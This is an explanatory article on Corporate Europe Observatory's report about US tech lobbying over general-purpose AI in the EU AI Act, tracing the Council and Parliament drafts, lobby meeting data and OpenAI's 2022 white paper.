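# Corporate Europe Observatory's "The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine" and the fight over general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

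## How general-purpose AI entered the draft AI Act, 2021–2022

*The lobbying ghost in the machine* is a February 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) on how US technology companies lobbied over the European Union's draft Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). Its main claim is that Google, Microsoft and other large firms, with help from industry-funded groups and the US government, weakened the draft and won special treatment for general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can serve many uses, such as a large language model. CEO is a Brussels research and campaign group that works to expose and challenge corporate influence over EU policy. It writes as an advocate, and it ends its summary of the findings by asking readers to sign a petition.

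The claim's accuracy depends partly on what the drafts required of companies that build general-purpose AI. Those requirements changed several times between November 2021 and December 2022.

### How the EU makes a law, and the four levels of risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law like the AI Act. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then each work out their own changes. In the Parliament, committees do most of this under lead members called rapporteurs (for the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache). In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the text article by article, and the country that holds the presidency writes the compromise drafts. The presidency rotates every six months, so the Council texts below carry the names of Slovenia, France and the Czech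 Republic.

When the governments agree on a common negotiating position, they adopt it as a "general approach". Once the Parliament has a position too, negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to settle on a single text. The Parliament and the Council must then both approve that text.

The Commission published its AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI by what people use it for, at four levels:

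- Unacceptable risk: a ban, for example on social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour.
- High risk: uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and migration. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must meet a chapter of requirements and carry out a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets them.
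- Limited risk: chatbots and deepfakes, for instance, where the duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- Minimal risk: spam filters, video games and most other AI, with voluntary codes of conduct.

CEO's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) put the high-risk group at an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. The law now in force keeps the four risk levels, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that legislators have since delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

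### Why a model without a fixed purpose fits badly

Much of the high-risk chapter depends on a system's "intended purpose". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version ministers adopted that December, defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider has to look for risks in view of that purpose, train the system on data that represent the people on whom customers will use it, and state the purpose in the instructions.

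Unlike a tool that screens CVs, a large language model has no single purpose in this sense. The same model can translate a menu, draft a complaint to a landlord and rank job applicants, and its developer may not learn how it is being used until customers have built their products.

The Commission at first proposed no special rule for general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that CEO obtained, it had not thought a definition necessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". This makes some sense, since a model harms a job applicant only when it is used in a hiring tool. But it puts the whole burden on whoever builds the hiring tool, even when the fault is in the underlying model.

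A small firm might license a large language model from a big developer and use it to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Depending on where the law places the duties, the firm or the developer must do three things before the tool goes on sale: set up a risk management system (Article 9 of the draft), examine the training and test data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10), and write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the tool complies (Article 11).

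| Task | (a) Only the small firm has duties | (b) The developer has some of them | (c) The model counts as high-risk, and the developer has them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The firm looks for ways the tool could harm applicants, without a view into the model | The developer deals with weaknesses in the model, the firm with risks in hiring | The developer must anticipate hiring along with every other high-risk use |
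| Data checks | The firm checks the CVs it uses for tuning and testing, and has to take the model's training data on trust | The developer checks the training data, the firm its own CVs | The developer checks the training data against every high-risk use |
| Documentation | The firm writes the whole file from whatever the developer chooses to disclose | Each documents its own part, and the developer passes information on | The developer writes the whole file |

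Under (a), the firm can still test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the firm can adjust its instructions to the model or filter the output. But it cannot inspect the text the model was trained on, and it may not be able to retrain the model.

Arrangement (c) has the opposite problem. The developer holds the training data but does not know which jobs, countries or applicants the tool will be used for, while Article 10 requires data suited to the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting. Companies pressed this valid objection in 2022. Sharing the duties, as in (b), puts each task closer to whoever has the knowledge for it, but works only if the developer hands over enough information, some of which it will regard as a trade secret.

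### Slovenia's draft: outside the law until somebody uses it

The term "general purpose AI system" entered the draft through an exemption. On 29 November 2021 the Slovenian presidency circulated a first partial compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which added Article 52a. Under the article's first paragraph, selling or using a general-purpose system "shall not, by themselves only," bring that system under the Act. The presidency explained that such systems have no intended purpose as the law defines the term, so putting one on the market should not trigger any of the requirements.

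Article 52a left general-purpose AI outside the law as a product in its own right, but its second and third paragraphs applied the law at the point of use. Anyone who marketed or used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the provider of that system and took on a provider's duties. This went further than the CV example suggests. On the wording of the second paragraph, an employer with no product of its own that used a general chatbot to rank applicants would also have become a provider, as would a developer that sold its own model as a recruitment tool.

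Commentators at the time disagreed about what the article excluded. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the Council as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope. The think tank Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes them as outside the scope unless somebody combines them with a high-risk application, which is closer to the text. In practice the difference mattered little to a developer that sold only the general model, because it had no obligations under either reading. It didn't even have to give information to the small firm, which was left with arrangement (a).

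### France's draft: a shorter list of duties

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed its predecessor's approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c near the front of the Act.

Because general-purpose systems have no specific intended purpose, the French drafters wanted developers to read "intended purpose" in each requirement as the system's *possible* use in a high-risk setting. The duties applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, and it is hard to think of a large language model that could not be. They also applied to developers who released only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to their customers.

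The French picked the high-risk chapter's requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15), along with most of the rules on instructions for use (parts of Article 13). They left out automatic logging (Article 12) and design for human oversight (Article 14). Developers would check their own compliance by "internal control", with no outside body involved. They would compare their technical documentation with the requirements and confirm that their design process and later monitoring matched that documentation. A recruitment tool would also have gone through internal control under the Commission's proposal, so developers of general-purpose systems benefited more from the shorter list of requirements and from not having to verify a quality management system as part of the check.

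For the small firm, the most useful part was probably the requirement that developers cooperate with downstream providers (companies that build their own products on somebody else's model) and give them the information they need to comply. Under this requirement, which is roughly arrangement (b), developers could still protect their trade secrets.

The text exempted micro, small and medium-sized developers. It also exempted any provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

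National officials discussed the articles on 17 May, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records. According to the minutes Schyns quotes, some governments welcomed the articles, while others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission had earlier seen no need for a definition but now supported one.

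### The general approach of December 2022: more duties, later

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022, while companies were lobbying against the French articles. It kept the articles' structure but changed how and when they would take effect. The decisive change came in its third draft, in September. The selected requirements would no longer apply directly, and the Commission would instead have to write an implementing act, a secondary rule adopted under powers in the main law, after a detailed impact assessment (Council of the EU, 2022). A fourth draft, in October, also required the Commission to consider the AI value chain, the sequence of companies between a model and its final user (Council of the EU, 2022). National ambassadors backed the final version unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December.

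Under Article 4b(1) of the Council of the EU's final text, general-purpose systems that may serve as high-risk systems, or as components of them, would have to meet the requirements of the entire high-risk chapter, Articles 8 to 15. These cover:

- risk management;
- data governance;
- technical documentation;
- automatic logging;
- transparency and instructions for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

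On paper, this was more than France had asked for, because it restored logging, human oversight and the rest of the transparency article. Article 4b(2) added duties for providers, including registering the system, affixing the CE mark (the EU's sign of product conformity), correcting faults and monitoring the system after sale. Providers would still check their own compliance, through the procedure called internal control.

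But the requirements would bind nobody until the implementing acts applied, and those acts were to "specify and adapt" them in light of technical feasibility, the value chain and the market. It is impossible to tell from the text how much of the requirements would have remained. In their covering note, the Czech drafters wrote only that "certain requirements" would apply, which is narrower than the article itself. They also pointed out that governments would "keep the final say". A committee of national representatives votes on acts of this kind, and the Parliament does not.

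The Commission had to adopt the acts within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Schyns describes this as kicking the can down the road for at least a year and a half. Eighteen months was the longest the Commission could take after entry into force, but in December 2022 the Act still had to go through a Parliament vote and a trilogue, so her estimate of the delay was, if anything, low. Her description of the Commission's task as deciding *which* rules to adapt is less well supported. It matches the covering note, but Article 4b(1) already named the whole chapter.

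Campaigners disliked the postponement, and Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, also rejected it. Bitkom argued that a question with such consequences for companies belonged in the legislative process, not with the EU's administration.

In the CV example, the general approach comes close to (c) for the developer, but the small firm keeps its duties. Under Article 23a, anyone who put a general-purpose system on the market as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would become the provider of a new high-risk system, with the full set of duties. The developer would also have duties once the implementing acts applied, though its duty to give the firm the necessary information did not depend on those acts.

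A developer that met the conditions in Article 4c was exempt from every duty in Article 4b, including the duty to cooperate. The Czech drafters had tightened these conditions slightly by requiring a provider to exclude *all* high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information, where the French wording had been "any". The good-faith condition stayed, and a provider that learned of misuse had to take "necessary and proportionate" steps against it. A developer whose terms ruled out recruitment and every other high-risk use would have owed the small firm no information. If the firm went ahead anyway, it would have been back in arrangement (a) and also in breach of its licence. Whether a developer could rely on the exemption would have depended largely on how strictly authorities read "good faith" for a model that was obviously suitable for sorting CVs.

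*Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm note from WSGR Data Advisor, called the general approach broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal. The general approach was only the governments' opening position. Members of the European Parliament had tabled thousands of amendments, and their lead committees did not expect to vote before the first quarter of 2023. The final law would replace Article 4b with separate rules for general-purpose models.

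## What the February 2023 report found, and how far its evidence goes

*The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by Camille Schyns, presents the Czech compromise as a win for the companies that had campaigned against the French articles. Most of its evidence comes from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) obtained through access-to-documents requests from the Commission and, through Sweden's permanent representation in Brussels, from the Council. (The methods note has "Council of Europe", which is a separate human rights organisation, but the minutes quoted in the report are from the Council of the EU.) CEO also interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. With help from Parltrack, a project that collects European Parliament data, it scraped the lobby meetings that members of the Parliament (MEPs) had published by 16 January 2023.

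The requests turned up a good deal of what companies told the Commission but very little of what they told national governments, even though those governments rewrote the general-purpose articles in 2022. Schyns identifies OpenAI as a developer whose largest investor is Microsoft, but documents no lobbying by OpenAI.

### What the companies and their allies asked for

Google first raised the issue publicly in April 2022, when its vice-president Marian Croak told a Politico conference sponsored by Google that the balance of responsibility between "users, deployers and providers" needed to be "better distinguished". Schyns takes this to mean that only companies adapting a general model to a task should have to comply. Croak's words are vaguer than that, but Google was more explicit in a paper it sent to the Commission on 11 July. It wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk"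 and that the rules on data governance, transparency and human governance (presumably human oversight) "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". This was an exaggeration, since the French text left out human oversight and exempted developers that excluded high-risk uses in good faith.

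Microsoft was blunter in an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn. It saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, and argued that without knowing a tool's purpose "there is no way of being able to comply with any of the requirements". Schyns adds that Microsoft had privately warned of harm to start-ups, and cites the minutes of a July 2021 meeting with Roberto Viola of the Commission department in charge of the Act. On this point, the minutes mention only a discussion of the EU and US positions, "including the possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), without identifying who raised that impact. The meeting also took place more than four months before anyone added general-purpose AI to the draft.

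On 27 September ten trade associations, led by BSA (2022), urged the EU institutions to reject the general-purpose proposals outright. BSA represents business software companies, and according to Schyns, Microsoft created it in 1988. The associations warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of damage to open-source development. In a comment to CEO, BSA added that developers "large and small" would face requirements they sometimes could not technically meet. BSA took a milder position in the press. Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that it wanted a clearer split between developers and deployers, with each duty assigned to whoever was best placed to meet it.

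BSA announced its statement in a press release, but Schyns discusses it under the heading "Covert misleading ways" because she considers the search for signatures covert. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told CEO that Big Tech had asked some small firms in his network to sign, and that the Alliance had advised them against it. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It replied that these sponsors have no vote, that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that "many European startups are in the scope, too".

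Which group spoke for small firms depends on whether those firms build on other companies' models or train their own. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* calls on developers of cutting-edge systems to "carry a fair share of the burden", because this would lower costs for the firms that build on those systems. A start-up that trains its own model would take the opposite view. But the French draft had already exempted micro, small and medium-sized developers, so the worry about European start-ups applied mostly to those that had outgrown the exemption. The Alliance's position therefore seems the more natural one for small business, though this doesn't prove that sponsors dictated the other group's position.

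The phrase "covert misleading ways" comes from a complaint that three MEPs sent to the Parliament's president in July 2022. They objected to Big Tech-funded groups posing as the voice of small firms in the debate on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance then applied the phrase to the AI Act. CEO asked Axel Voss, shadow rapporteur for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), about SME Connect, one of the groups under suspicion. He said the network "merely facilitates discussions", takes no position of its own and sends MEPs no written input.

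In September 2022, the US government also shared a non-paper, an unofficial statement of its views, with the Czech presidency. It considered the definition of AI "over-inclusive" and the criteria for high-risk uses unclear. It said that applying the risk-management duties to all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". It wanted the law to distinguish the original developer from the organisation that puts the system to a high-risk use.

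Industry held these positions too. Schyns points to the $70 million that tech companies spent on lobbying Congress in 2021, and to a government advisory commission on AI chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, with members from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This is evidence that the companies had good access in Washington, but she cites no document connecting any of them to the drafting of the non-paper. The US government would probably have objected without prompting, since American firms would bear most of the cost.

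### Who should carry the duties

The companies' best argument is that a developer doesn't know the settings in which its customers will use the model, as the CV example shows. To meet the high-risk requirements, it would have to study recruitment, policing and border control, though its customers mostly want to summarise documents. The expense of compliance would fall on harmless uses as well, and some developers might not offer their models in Europe at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI could deprive the EU of "essential low-risk AI systems".

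The reply is also about knowledge. At an event on the French proposals, summarised in SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, Commission official Irina Orssich argued that users may be unable to comply because they had no part in the earlier steps, while providers were involved from the initial design. The small firm with the CV-ranking tool is in that position. DigitalEurope, a tech industry association, wanted the parties to be free to settle responsibilities by contract, but that helps little when a twenty-person firm licenses a model from Google on standard terms.

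Each side is right about some of the requirements. A developer can document its training data or protect the model against attacks without knowing the final use, but it cannot plan how a recruiter should supervise a hiring tool. Microsoft's phrase "any of the requirements" is therefore too broad, and a law that put every requirement on developers would impose some they cannot meet. *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), which the Czech industry confederation posted, made a more modest and more defensible request. It asked for the Act to define developers and deployers separately, because the Act's terms "provider" and "user" did not distinguish their roles well enough.

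### Meetings and amendments in the Parliament

Corporate Europe Observatory scraped records of 35,287 lobby meetings, of which 1,012 concerned AI and involved 551 lobbyists. Companies had 391 of these AI meetings and trade associations 174, together 56 per cent. Civil society groups had 130, or 13 per cent, and academics and think tanks 127. Corporate Europe Observatory ranks Google first with 28 meetings, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, the digital rights network EDRi with 11 and Meta with 10.

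Business clearly had more access than anyone else, but the evidence about Big Tech is weaker. Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 meetings, about 5 per cent of the total and 9 per cent of those with business. Associations such as DOT Europe, which had nine meetings, also lobbied for them, but much of the business lobbying must have come from elsewhere.

The figures also aren't limited to the AI Act. CEO counted a meeting if its title or related file mentioned AI, or if it mentioned AIDA, a Parliament committee that studied AI in general. A conversation about AI in hospitals would therefore count as much as one about general-purpose models. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces a summary by CEO, describes the 565 business meetings as "on the AI Act", but that is more than the data support.

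Only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings, and some did so only after CEO contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI, which Schyns reasonably finds doubtful. Assistants don't have to report meetings, although one told CEO that it is assistants and political advisers who "do the drafting". The true number of meetings is certainly higher, and the missing ones could change the shares in either direction.

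The EPP and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61 per cent of the industry meetings but 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left had nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13 per cent of the industry ones. These differences could reflect lobbyists' influence or views the MEPs already held, since MEPs choose many of their visitors. A free-market liberal may meet Google because they already agree.

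The groups' amendments, due in June 2022, divide along similar lines:

| Political group | What a developer would owe for a general-purpose system |
|---|---|
| Greens, the Left | All high-risk duties, because a system whose uses are "undetermined or indeterminate" would count as high-risk |
| EPP | A limited conformity assessment: risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
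| Renew | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Nothing for the general system by itself |

The objection that developers can't know how their systems will be used would have applied in full to the proposals from the Greens and the Left. Renew moved far towards the companies' position. Its shadow rapporteur, Svenja Hahn, justified an amendment as "addressing the roles of the various actors", which Schyns compares with the lobbyists' argument about responsibilities in the value chain. However, Hahn and her colleagues cited a Council proposal as the source of the article.

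The ECR amendment has the same origin. Its key words, that general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only," come under the Act, repeat the Slovenian presidency's Article 52a, which France had deleted in May. Members who wanted to spare developers could copy an official text and didn't need a lobbyist to supply one. The EPP's list of duties looks more like the French list with technical documentation removed. It includes data governance, one of the duties that Google called difficult or impossible a few weeks later.

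Schyns also describes slower routes of influence. Nearly half of the 52 members of the Commission's expert group on AI, set up in 2018, represented businesses, and nine of its academics and civil society members had funding ties to Big Tech. Andrea Renda, for instance, held the Google Chair at the College of Europe and worked for CEPS, a think tank with Big Tech funding that later led the study supporting the Commission's impact assessment. He and another member, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, have said they saw no conflict of interest. Looking ahead, Schyns worries about CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write the technical standards companies can use to show compliance. They told CEO they do not publish who takes part, but that an expert for small business had always attended. The expert group published its guidelines in 2019 and the standards were still to come, so neither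 can explain what happened to the general-purpose articles in 2022.

### From contact to influence

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) states on its web page for the report that "as it stands, the lobby blitz generated the desired results". Schyns is more careful in the report itself. She concedes that secrecy makes it difficult to establish how the lobbying played out in the Council, but writes that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". DataEthics' *Corporate Europe* keeps some of this caution, describing lobbying as "probably" the cause of the light treatment, while a post on Verfassungsblog (2023) repeats, as fact, CEO's statement that tech companies "have reduced safety obligations".

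Schyns's case most needs evidence about the Council. Its diplomats do not have to declare lobby meetings, and neither the French nor the Czech representation answered CEO's request for comment. Apart from Microsoft's open letter and the US non-paper, the evidence of contact with governments is one line in Commission minutes from October 2021, when Slovenia had not yet circulated its draft. In it, Facebook "indicated it is in touch" with member states and MEPs about the Act. Because the records are so poor, the lack of proof doesn't count for much against Schyns's case, but she still has to rely on inference.

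The timing makes that harder. The Czech presidency's September draft moved the general-purpose duties into a later implementing act. BSA published its statement on 27 September, at most three days before the draft, and may have published it afterwards. The non-paper also dates from September, and Microsoft's letter from some point that autumn. Google's July paper clearly came first, but Google sent it to the Commission. Companies may well have made the same points to governments over the summer without leaving a record.

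Similar wording is weak evidence too. In October the Czech drafters told the Commission to consider the AI value chain, an expression that BSA had used weeks before. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also used it, while asking for the opposite. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used language models to match lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019, and checked the matches against retweets and published meetings. Their best method scored 0.77 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. But they stress that a match means similar views on an issue, which may or may not result from influence.

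Microsoft and BSA wanted no rules for general-purpose AI, but the Council's general approach accepted the whole high-risk chapter in principle. Developers gained time and a chance to argue for lighter duties before the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's later *Byte by byte* (2023) comes closer to describing this outcome. It says the Council proposed some of the high-risk requirements and pushed "the hard questions" into the future.

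Google seems to have been unhappy even with the exemption for developers that exclude high-risk uses, which Schyns describes as a possible loophole. According to the minutes, when the Commission pointed out the exemption, this "was of concern to Google". Schyns does not explain why, but one possible reason is that a developer who rules out uses in recruitment and education also gives up customers in those fields.

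Governments also had their own reasons. Some had opposed covering general-purpose AI when they first discussed the French articles in May 2022, and the unknown-use problem was real regardless of who raised it. Interior ministries would have wanted the Council's exemptions for law enforcement and national security even without lobbying from Silicon Valley, though Schyns lists those exemptions among the outcomes of the process.

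*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A company that persuades officials with a correct technical point therefore hasn't captured them. One interviewee, from a European think tank, said that moving requirements from developers to deployers, the outcome CEO feared, could be a case of capture. But most of the 17 interviews concerned US policy, and on the AI Act the paper cites CEO and press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm CEO's findings. Such confirmation is scarce in general. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) observe that advocacy groups and civil society organisations have done most of the work on the capture of AI regulation. They sort 249 instances of capture mechanisms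 from 100 news articles into types, but don't try to measure the extent of capture.

An older data set is relevant to the suspicion that business associations were fronts for Big Tech. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, from 1 to 5. Businesses averaged 4.18 and NGOs 4.72, so companies wanted laxer rules but still largely supported regulation. Tech firms, at 4.06, did not differ significantly from other businesses, at 4.22. The consultation predates the dispute over general-purpose AI, and a firm can favour human oversight in principle while resisting it for its own model. Still, a federation like BusinessEurope, which complained that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted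 the Act's risk-based approach, may have held that view without prompting from Google.

Google and Meta did not respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's questions, and Microsoft was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment. The report therefore takes the companies' positions from what they had written to officials or declared in public.

Schyns ended the report by predicting that the trilogue would produce a narrower definition of AI and an exemption for fundamental AI research. She thought strict obligations for general-purpose systems were "highly unlikely", and called this "a victory for the tech giants". Her forecast was reasonable in February 2023, because the Council had left the details to the Commission and a note in the margin of the Parliament's working text set general-purpose AI aside for separate treatment. But Schyns also reported that MEPs had taken a step towards classing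 as high-risk those systems that generate text or images people could mistake for human work, a group that might include ChatGPT.

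## From ChatGPT to the final law, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. The Parliament's rapporteurs had already proposed, in their April 2022 draft, to treat text generators as high-risk if people could mistake the output for human work. In March 2023 they proposed similar treatment for systems that produce complex texts without human oversight.

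### From high-risk chatbots to Article 28b

Under the March proposal, ChatGPT would have counted as high-risk whatever people used it for, which is arrangement (c) in the CV example. Axel Voss of the EPP objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023 that CEO covered. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, told CEO that OpenAI gave her a presentation on ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", while members of Microsoft's ethics team pressed for voluntary commitments.

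The Parliament dropped the idea in the following months, and Corporate Europe Observatory infers from this that the lobbying worked. The timing is consistent with that, but there are other explanations. By February, the Parliament's working text had already set general-purpose AI aside for separate treatment, and the rapporteurs would have struggled to win a majority against the EPP, the Parliament's largest group.

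MEPs settled on a new Article 28b for "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. MEPs justified the article by citing the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*.

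A foundation model would not automatically be high-risk, but its developer would have to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The developer would also have to check the training data for bias and work to reduce the model's environmental impact. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that the output was AI-generated, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyright-protected material used in training. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published in Social Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner Bram Vranken describes these obligations as basically a duty of due diligence.

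Unlike the Council, the Parliament wrote its requirements directly into the law. It adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights thought the article much narrower than the Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. A Stanford University study found that providers largely did not meet the proposed requirements and scored especially low on copyright and energy, so the article would still have forced companies to change their behaviour.

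### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

Six days after the vote, TIME published the first evidence that OpenAI had lobbied on the Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on documents that the Commission released under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried aloud that general-purpose systems would become high-risk by default. That September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, in which OpenAI made four main requests:

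- **Misuse:** A developer with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse could not use the French draft's exemption. OpenAI wanted to replace that condition with a duty to assess possible misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it.
- **Generated content:** The Parliament should drop the rapporteurs' April 2022 clause on text and images that pass for genuine, and rely on the Act's labelling rules.
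- **Updates:** A change that made a system safer should not trigger a new conformity assessment.
- **Education and employment:** The high-risk list should cover systems with a material effect on people's opportunities, and leave out tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions.

The argument for the first request is good. The French wording gave developers an incentive not to look for misuse, since a developer that never looks has no reason to expect any. OpenAI's replacement would have removed that incentive, but it would also have let a developer keep its exemption when it knew customers were misusing the model, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

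OpenAI asked for less on recruitment than the headline suggests. Its proposed wording kept "screening or filtering applications" on the high-risk list, and the company said it would not support using GPT-3, its language model at the time, to decide who was eligible for a job. The CV-ranking tool would have stayed high-risk, and the small firm would probably have had to find another supplier.

Two of OpenAI's requests match later versions of the text. The Parliament's June 2023 position did not include the clause on generated content. "They got what they asked for," Chander told TIME. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that a new exemption for systems without a material impact on decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council kept its good-faith condition on misuse in December 2022. Perrigo reports no change that matches the request on safety updates.

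Perrigo also calls the June version "the final text of the E.U. law", but it was only the Parliament's negotiating position. The matches do not show that OpenAI caused the changes, because Google and Microsoft had also argued against high-risk status for general models, and other firms, including Uber, wanted more flexibility in the high-risk list.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper, which described how the company deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and drew on that experience to comment on the draft. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had supported the separate category for foundation models. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but soon withdrew the threat.

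### What the companies sent to governments in 2023

In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory published *Byte by byte*, its follow-up to Schyns's report. It counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had reported in 2023 up to 12 October, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations. OpenAI, a newcomer among the leading lobbyists, had seven. As in the February report, this count is not limited to meetings about the Act. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 (87 per cent) were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with an academic or research institute. The group later put the business share of Commission meetings for the whole of 2023 at 78 per cent.

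The more valuable evidence came from the Swedish government, which released papers that companies had sent to EU member states during the trilogue. Schyns had lacked records of this kind. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and copied the layout of the negotiators' working document, with one column each for the Commission, Parliament and Council texts and a fourth, headed "Meta's suggestion", where the agreed wording would go. Few campaign groups could produce such a document. But CEO does not trace how many of Meta's suggestions entered the law.

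Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, but asked for it to be softened. It wanted to delete references to the independent experts who would have helped check models under the Parliament's approach, and to exempt models that a company did not place on the market. In August, the US government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

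Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright rule. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta said the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. All three also resisted reporting on environmental impact, which Microsoft wanted to replace with "energy efficiency".

By October, negotiators were considering tiers, with the heaviest duties for "very capable" models. Microsoft argued in a paper dated 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable category. The press first reported the tiered approach four days later, and CEO concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. That is plausible, but the idea was already circulating: Google had written in early September that the rules should focus on "the most capable foundation models" when used for high-risk purposes. Unlike Microsoft, Google then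 asked governments to reject the new tier. It compared the approach to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

In November the talks nearly collapsed because of opposition from France, Germany and Italy, and MEPs walked out of a meeting over foundation models. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes them as opposing "un-tested norms" for the models.

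Under their plan, developers would publish technical sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes. A European authority would monitor compliance. Sanctions could be introduced only after systematic breaches of the code and an impact assessment. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war".

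This points to a different explanation for the weakening of the text. France and Germany each had a start-up they hoped would compete with the American firms. Mistral AI, in Paris, had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. The governments' stated reason, according to Briganti (2023), was that excessive administration would stifle innovation in a critical sector. They also had a commercial reason for applying the code to small developers. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they feared that customers would trust European start-ups less if only the big American providers were bound.

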